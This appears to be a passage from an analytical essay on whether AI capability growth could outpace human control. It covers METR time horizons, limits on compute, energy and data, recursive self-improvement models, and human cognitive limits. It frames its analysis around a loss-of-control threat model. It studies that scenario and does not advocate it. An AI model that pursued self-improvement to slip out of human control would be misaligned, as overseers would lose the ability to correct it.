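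These rates are less sensitive to errors in the human task times than the horizons themselves are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks, which METR treats as exactly known. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis took failed human attempts into account, and a systematic error the size of the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

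In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need to do it. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of this flat range and GPT-5's was well above it, so some of the rapid growth between them may reflect the tasks METR chose.

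By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of long tasks. The tasks behind its original measure had mostly taken people eight hours or less, as METR (2026) noted in a February progress report. The January set had 31 longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. When a model passes nearly every task, the results contain no length at which it fails half the time, so METR has to extrapolate that length from the fitted curve. This is why its warning applied to readings above 16 hours. A flat stretch on its chart after that point would have reflected a limit of the test.

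Other tests also became too easy to measure further progress. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The newer model clearly crossed a threshold, but a growth rate can't be calculated from a jump between no successes and all successes.

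In November, METR replaced its task set with much longer and more open-ended work, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

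The ECI did not hit a ceiling in the same way, and its growth rate barely changed. On the November dashboard, it was still rising by 14 points a year. At 4 to 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that is a doubling every 3.4 to 4.3 months, close to METR's figures for recent years. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

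After eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that scores on the company's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the change to AI help with research. Its figure includes unreleased models, so the public index could not yet show all of the gain. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

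Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which would raise its own rate without raising the frontier's. His larger complaint is that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do. From company data, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, likewise found that neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when tested on Epoch's own work, though both top Epoch's index.

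Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower. OpenAI's figures only partly support him. In its *Research acceleration*, the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a curve like METR's to these four numbers gives a rough estimate of the agents' time horizons.

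| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Approximate doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The figures in the 80% row are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than any in the data, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But if the pattern is real, agents soon completed much longer tasks some of the time, while the length of task they could complete reliably barely increased. METR's benchmark gives no reason to expect this, since its trends at 50% and 80% success are very similar. Anyone who relies on the growth premise should therefore specify a success rate as well as a kind of task.

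### How long the inputs can keep growing

Spending shows most plainly that the present pace must end. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. The same entry puts the growth at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. At fourfold a year, Anthropic alone would need $1 trillion a year in a little over two years, which is about the level that the whole industry's yearly capital spending is now approaching. In under six years, it would need more than the world economy now produces in a year.

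Chip production is growing more slowly than the leading developers' use of chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A developer can outgrow the supply only by taking a larger share of it. If a developer's compute grows fivefold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold, its share doubles every year, so a company with an eighth of the world's AI chips would have all of them after three years. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may capture a much larger share within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the industry can produce chips.

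Electricity supply and construction time limit how fast data centres can grow. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest centres draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build. If computing power kept growing fivefold a year, a site two years from now would need 25 times as much. Even if chips needed a third less electricity for the same work each year, that site would draw about 11 gigawatts. Meta's planned Hyperion centre should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, roughly two and a half times the computing power of Colossus 2.

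Developers can also use more compute, at least for a while, by linking several sites or training for longer. Longer training has supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Epoch AI expects developers to reach that length around 2027, give or take two years. If run length stopped growing while the other trends continued, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold.

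Existing hardware could also support much larger training runs. The largest known run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Colossus 2, a data center that already exists, could perform about 28 times as many in nine months at 40% of its theoretical speed. That is about two years of growth at fivefold a year.

Developers may run short of text before they run short of chips. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human writing at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe, training data should grow with the square root of compute, or about 2.2-fold a year. Chinchilla used 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, so at that pace a model would need the entire stock by about the end of 2028.

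Reinforcement learning partly avoids this shortage, because a model can produce its own attempts at a problem and learn from the ones that succeed. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. A computer can't quickly check whether a research direction is a good one. The data limit may therefore slow progress on work that needs judgement but barely affect progress on checkable work, which is roughly the pattern in METR's November results.

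METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But it had no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

If a quantity x approaches a ceiling K along the standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, its growth rate is r × (1 − x/K), where r is its growth rate without a ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, x grows at 99% of r, and its growth rate doesn't fall to half of r until x is halfway to the ceiling. The three quantities in the following table each start at 1 and would double every period without a ceiling.

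| Periods | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 91 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 99.7 |

After five periods, the quantity with a ceiling of 100 has reached a quarter of that ceiling but is only 24% below the exponential. The upper confidence limit METR gave for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, so a shortfall of that size would fall within the uncertainty. METR declines to fit a logistic to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and with only the left side of the curve available, tiny changes in the data produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, the lack of a visible slowdown is only weak evidence that no ceiling exists.

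Anyone who predicts a ceiling also has to say what it limits. Progress from one method can level off while another takes over, as reasoning models did when they more than doubled the ECI's rate of growth. A limit on spending would slow the growth in effective compute without stopping it, because chips and algorithms would keep improving. How much it would slow capability growth depends on the share of past progress that came from algorithms, which is the uncertain quantity in the first table. Suppose each tenfold rise in effective compute adds a constant number of ECI points, and spending on training stops growing, so that training compute rises only by the 49% a year that better chips provide.

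| Yearly gain from algorithms | ECI points per tenfold effective compute | ECI points a year with flat spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no gain) | 20 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

At the present 14 points a year, the index rises 42 points in three years. If spending stayed flat, the same rise would take less than five years with a sixfold gain from algorithms, and twelve years with no gain. The delay would probably be longer than the sixfold figure implies, because researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms.

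A defender of the argument for loss of control can accept every limit in this section, because a limit on capability prevents loss of control only if it lies below the level at which control fails. Exponential growth cannot continue forever, but it could pass that level before it stops.

But some tasks have ceilings that no amount of compute can raise. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat another one, and small errors in measuring today's weather ruin any forecast for a particular day months ahead. The defender of the argument still has to show that the tasks that matter for control have no such ceiling below the point where control fails, and this can't be worked out from the growth of chips and budgets. If there is no such ceiling, limits on spending, electricity and data mostly affect when machines reach that point.

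## Growth from AI systems that improve AI systems

So far, people have supplied most of the ideas behind better AI. If AI systems take over more of that research, each gain in capability could help produce the next, and growth might continue even after spending and chip supplies stop rising so quickly. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. A company whose engineers use one model to help build the next already has a weak form of it, even if no program rewrites its own code.

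### The missing step in Good's argument

I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

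Good's premises support the claim that the machine can design a better one, but they leave open how much better and how soon. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 50% more capable, that successor designs one that is 25% more capable, and the gains keep halving. Every machine in the line designs a better one, as Good said, yet none reaches 2.4 times the capability of the first. Good must also assume that each improvement makes the next at least as easy.

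Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that explosive growth need not follow even if machines do all the research, because ideas may become harder to find or some part of the process may not keep up. A post by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, compares machine design to chess, where adding computing power brings less and less improvement. The writer finds it very plausible that machine design has similar diminishing returns.

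### What the exponent decides

Researchers often write the loop as a single equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is the capability of AI systems on some scale, t is time, and dA/dt is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r, so the exponent r measures how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If r is 0, better systems don't speed up progress and growth is linear. If r is 1, speed is proportional to capability and growth is exponential. The growth premise is therefore that r is at least 1.

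If k is 1 and A starts at 1, the solutions are (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5, e^t for r = 1, and 1 ÷ (1 − t/2)² for r = 1.5.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before when r is 0.5, and 29% less time when r is 1.5. In the second case, the infinitely many doubling times add up to exactly 2, so the curve has a vertical asymptote at time 2.

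In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad recalls a famous 1960 model that used such a curve and implied that world population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Toby Ord, also a philosopher, discusses these curves in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. But such a curve could still describe a long stretch of growth better than an exponential does, until something interrupts it.

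### Where the exponent comes from

To find out what r might be, Ord starts from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In the version for AI, A is the computational efficiency of the software, L is the number of researchers, and δ is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as efficient, the same researchers need twice as long to improve it by another 1%.

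If the number of researchers stays fixed, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of technology to population growth, which kept adding researchers.

AI could supply researchers much faster. If computers with total power C run AI researchers with efficiency A, they provide C × A units of research labour. Putting that in place of L gives

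dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

so r is now 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes the next percentage gain 2^β times harder. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, for example, a fixed human workforce gives an r of 0.6 and an AI workforce gives 1.2.

The derivation assumes that AI can do all the research labour as well as people can. It describes growth in the number of AI researchers, but not in their intelligence. Ord regards it as something of a lower bound because AI systems could also work on their intelligence. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concludes from empirical evidence that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

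### Why the length of each round matters

In the equation with A^r, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this depends on the choice of equation. If dA/dt is A × log A, a quantity that starts at 2 reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually exceeds every exponential but remains finite at every date.

That is a narrow special case if progress feeds back instantly. In practice, a better model can't help with research until developers have designed and trained it. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. If it never falls below a month, at most 12 rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't become infinite.

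A vertical asymptote therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough to keep the total time finite. If successive rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds fit into two years. The gains must also add up without limit, but they can get smaller from round to round.

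Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In this model, AI systems that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. The table adds a minimum time per doubling to this model.

| Shortest possible doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
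| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years (no speed-up) | 20 years | 40 years |
| Six months | 7 years | 12 years |
| One month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years |
| No minimum | just under 4 years | just under 4 years |

Only the last row has an asymptote, but a one-month minimum delays the millionfold gain by little more than a year. The argument for loss of control depends on capability passing some limit, which can happen without infinite growth. Ord's result is therefore a better objection to predictions of infinite growth than to the growth premise.

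Ord expects generation times to reach a minimum because improvement involves many loops that take different amounts of time. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process takes decades, and designing better training takes months. An agent can redesign the software around a fixed model in seconds, but gains from that alone would probably run out soon. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a faster exponential when generation times stopped falling, and then level off.

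His analysis also implies that measuring faster-than-exponential growth is not enough to predict an asymptote. Capability that grows 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, for example, need not be heading for one. Some measures can even become infinite harmlessly. METR's time horizon would do so if a system completed every kind of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, even if the system still lacked creativity or learned slowly.

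### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that anyone has given good reason to expect a long period of accelerating growth afterwards that makes them orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He gives five reasons for doubt and criticises two well-known defences of the idea, by the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom.

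One reason is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites computer chips, where research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies put in far more labour and money.

Defenders can accept the chip example as evidence that ideas get harder to find and still expect the feedback to outweigh this. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors about three million times, while the research needed rose only eighteenfold. In Jones's equation, these figures give β a value of about 0.19 if λ is 1. If AI had supplied all of that research labour, and its supply had grown in step with the number of transistors, r would have been about 1.8. A lower λ reduces β in the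 same proportion, so r stays above 1. However, the calculation ignores the factories and equipment that chip research also needed.

The same figures bear on Bostrom's argument. He calculates the rate at which intelligence grows by dividing the design effort that goes into AI by the effort required for one more unit of intelligence. If design effort rises in proportion to intelligence, I, while the required effort falls as 1/I, then intelligence grows at a rate proportional to I², which is the growth equation with r = 2. Bostrom supported the falling requirement with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had produced the doublings. Thorstad correctly objects that effort had risen greatly, but correcting for this lowers r only from 2 to about 1.8.

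His other, stronger objection to Bostrom, which is also one of his five general reasons, is that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but it's hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs.

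Part of this comes from the choice of scale, since Elo ratings in chess are logarithmic. Thorstad invites defenders to name a performance measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. But he also asks why a gain on the chosen measure should bring a proportional gain in the ability to design AI, and changing the scale doesn't resolve that question.

Whether the loop can run away depends on how the supply of research labour grows with A. If it rises only with the logarithm of A, Jones's equation becomes dA/dt = δ × (log A)^λ × A^(1−β), and growth is eventually slower than exponential for any β above 0. Defenders of the argument can reply that software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many copies, even if no copy is more intelligent, so labour rises in proportion to A. The remaining question is how far many ordinary researchers can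 substitute for a few excellent ones.

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is about the work AI can't speed up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole runs ten times faster at most. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could end a growth spurt. Code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for instance, can at most double in speed. Experiments may be a more serious bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. If better ideas still require large experiments, adding AI researchers won't help much unless the company also adds chips.

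This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but as Ord points out, a tenfold speed-up would still pack a decade of progress into each year. AI systems might also learn to do the remaining tenth of the work, so the bottleneck may not last.

Chipmaking also faces physical and financial limits. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten atoms across, that packing in more of them creates dangerous heat, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Like the limits on spending and electricity, these refute the argument only if they stop growth before people lose control.

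The remaining reason is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and Thorstad thinks Chalmers falls well short of this standard. Chalmers claims that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportional increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing helped create the computer, while an average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of the field, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

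Defenders could cite current trends instead of Turing. The Effective Altruism Forum post *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* multiplies 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute by a threefold gain from improvements after training to get growth of about 45 times a year. Thorstad would object that a few years of fast growth don't show how long it will last, and that much of the growth comes from spending that can't keep rising at this rate.

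But defenders of the growth premise also have less to prove than defenders of an explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an explosion. It could still be fast enough for people to lose control, and the argument set out at the beginning doesn't require that to happen by any particular time.

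### How strong the loop is now

Most published figures on AI's part in AI companies' research come from the companies themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were merging about eight times as much code each day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

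Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when employees gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

These figures show that researchers use AI much more, but not how much faster research has become. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that growing AI participation doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. An AI system could lead a quarter of a company's projects and contribute little if those projects were easy, or lead very few and contribute a great deal if it found one important algorithm.

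METR tried a more direct test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain took people roughly 16 hours of work. The Decoder reported that six AI models, each starting from a recent record with up to $10,000 to spend, made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to apple-picking robots, because they have so far made only the easiest improvements, the low-hanging fruit.

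Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three ratios of proportional changes: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when models improve, and how much models improve when algorithms do. If the product exceeds 1, progress can accelerate without more researchers or chips.

They set the first response at about 1 because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had each roughly tripled every year. They set the third at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index (ECI). With these values, the loop can sustain itself only if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

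Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models 16 ECI points apart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, to see how close the field is to a 15% productivity gain per ECI point. When the older model came out in February 2025, there was little clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or about 9% per ECI point. Even this estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high, is below 15%.

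The result is sensitive to both inputs, however. In a METR survey, other technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. For algorithmic progress, Epoch AI's central estimate is sixfold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate of tenfold. Their formula gives the following results if research effort triples each year in every case. A figure of 2 means the loop would have to be twice as strong to sustain itself, and a figure below 1 means it could already do so.

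| Gain in researchers' productivity | Gain per ECI point | Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7.3 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Most figures in the table support the conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but the most favourable ones support the opposite. Research effort is probably growing more than threefold a year now, which would raise every number in the table. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

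Naam's estimate is close to the pessimistic extreme. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop of AI systems improving AI systems would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. When he wrote this in September, he saw little improvement in OpenAI's results on real research tasks, but its agents' success rates had risen by October, which doesn't fit that reading well.

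In September, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress, but when METR investigated in November, it estimated the acceleration at about twofold. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration.

This is the best evidence so far that the loop matters, although Anthropic supplied the data and redacted parts of the report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He thinks people surprised by the result had underestimated the trend. He also reports that the missing material includes METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge such an extrapolation.

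A twofold acceleration doesn't show that r exceeds 1. If AI doubled the speed of research once and then made no further difference, growth would still be exponential, with half the doubling time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can also accelerate while each improvement takes more work, because more contributors work in parallel and share their results. Anthropic's computing budget was also growing throughout the period. A clean test would require holding staff and chips constant and checking whether progress still accelerated, but no company is likely to do this voluntarily.

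Writers also add to the confusion by using the term "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, says that a doubled pace would largely meet Anthropic's definition. But Cunningham and colleagues report that this definition requires a technology to have fully automated its own improvement, and a company can double its pace long before that. In a July note on the work, METR (2026) explains that some writers use the term for any feedback, so the researchers preferred to ask whether the acceleration could sustain itself, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

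### What is left of the growth premise

Capability can keep compounding for some time without a self-sustaining loop, because companies are still adding chips, money and researchers. The loop matters more once growth in those inputs slows. If AI labour can then make up for the missing growth in human research, progress continues at a similar pace or accelerates. If experiments or data limit what AI labour can add, progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work. We can't yet tell which will happen, because growth with r at 0.9 looks much the same as growth with r at 1.1 for several years, and the measurements are far too imprecise to distinguish them.

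Acceleration might also be limited to certain kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to run. AI systems could therefore become far better at optimising code, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at work that needs judgement. The list of tasks at which machines outperform people would grow faster, but unevenly, so faster gains on a research benchmark wouldn't show that every kind of capability was accelerating.

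Still, even a loop too weak to sustain itself shortens the warning people get. If the time horizon grew at twice METR's earlier pace, it would go from Claude Opus 4.6's level to one working month in eight months instead of 16.

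## Whether human cognition stays fixed

"Human cognition" can mean the unaided brain, a person with tools, or people organised in institutions such as firms, laboratories and governments. To defend the premise that human cognition stays fixed, Butler and Hawking pointed to slow biological change, which is evidence only about the unaided brain. People trying to control an advanced AI system would use tools or institutions, so the other two meanings matter more to whether they would lose control.

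### A century of intelligence tests

Even without tools, human cognitive performance has changed. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Over a hundred years, that is about 30 points, or two standard deviations. If the whole rise were a gain in general ability, the average person at the end of the century would have ranked in about the top 2% at the beginning.

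The rise has since slowed or reversed in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. Norway has unusually good evidence on the cause because the army tested nearly every young man. In *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 and found that the average rose up to the 1975 birth year and then fell.

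Some researchers had suspected a genetic cause. If parents with low scores have more children, average ability might decline over generations, and better schools and nutrition might have hidden this for decades. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested the idea by comparing brothers. On average, a younger brother does not inherit worse genes than an older one, so a genetic decline would appear between families but not within them.

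In the simplest comparison in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019), scores declined much less within families than overall. But a growing number of men had no score, and these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw data understated the decline. Once the researchers adjusted for this, for changes in how younger brothers fare, and for the tendency of a top scorer's brothers to be closer to average, the trends within and between families matched. The causes of the decline must therefore be environmental, although the study doesn't identify them.

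Unaided human cognitive performance rose and then fell within thirty years while the genes behind it hardly changed, so slow evolution doesn't guarantee that performance stays fixed.

It is less clear how much ability itself changed. According to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, past gains were about twice as large on tests of fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) as on tests of acquired knowledge. In Austria, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the general factor g weakened, meaning that people who did well on one kind of question were less likely to do well on the others. This looks more like specialisation than all-round improvement. The fall in Norwegian scores may also be partly due to the tests. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions outdated vocabulary questions and young people who rely on their devices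 for arithmetic.

A test score ranks a person against others who took the same test. The ranking is informative within one generation, where high scorers tend to get more education and earn more. It is much less informative when comparing generations that grew up with different schools and technology, and *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* repeats the warning that higher scores do not make younger people smarter in practice. This dispute hardly matters for the argument about AI, because even if every point was a real gain, scores rose by only three points a decade.

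### Ten bits a second

The brain seems to have a speed limit, which is another reason to think it is fixed. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that people take in or act on only about 10 bits of information a second, whatever they are doing. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

They count the outcomes a person could have produced in a given time and take the logarithm to base 2. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

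People seem to be slow even at tasks that don't depend on their fingers. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one champion memorised his in about 5.5 seconds, which is about 12 bits a second. By the same method, the record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards works out at 18 bits a second, and for binary digits at 5. The light-sensitive cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

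Some of the values Zheng and Meister list are well above 10 bits a second: 28 to 45 for reading, 39 for speech and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Part of the spread comes from differences in method. They give 13 for listening to English because they assume that the listener exploits all of the language's predictability, while the figure of 39 was calculated without that assumption. Xie and Alanwar (2026) collect such estimates in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* and consider them accurate only to about an order of magnitude.

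Critics object that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024), in the *New York Times*, that counting these signals would give a far higher rate, although he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". To estimate part of what is left out, Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the question, calculates that describing 14 groups of joints, with ten positions each, ten times a second takes about 465 bits a second.

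The two figures measure different things. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that Zheng and Meister count only choices that change the outcome of a task. When someone solves a Rubik's cube, they count the choice of which face to turn but not the practised finger movements that turn it. On this reading, the limit applies to choosing, which is the part of cognition most relevant to control.

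Zheng and Meister make a short version of the argument from divergence. They expect machines to excel at every human task "simply because their computing power doubles every two years", and advise people to keep off the roads of the future as snails should keep off highways. But bits per second measure the speed of a person's choices, not their quality. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a move carries about 5 bits whether a beginner or a world champion makes it. A low rate is also compatible with efficient learning. By the age of 20, a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words, according to Xie and Alanwar, which is a thousand to a hundred thousand times less than a large language model trains on. The bits-per-second estimate is good evidence that human speed is nearly fixed, but it is not much evidence about human judgement.

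### Changing the genes

Genetic engineering is the slower of the two remedies Hawking proposed, because an altered embryo takes about 20 years to become an adult. Kurzweil called this "absurdly slow" and expected machines to surpass the human level before the first engineered generation grew up.

The most practical version is embryo selection. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation produce several embryos, and a laboratory ranks them by a genetic score that predicts later test results. The expected gain in IQ points is roughly

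gain = k × 15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in test results that the genetic score predicts. Dividing by 2 adjusts for siblings differing less than strangers. The number k is how far the best of a group usually lies above the group's average, in standard deviations. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Variation the genetic score predicts | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
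| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points | 18.8 points |
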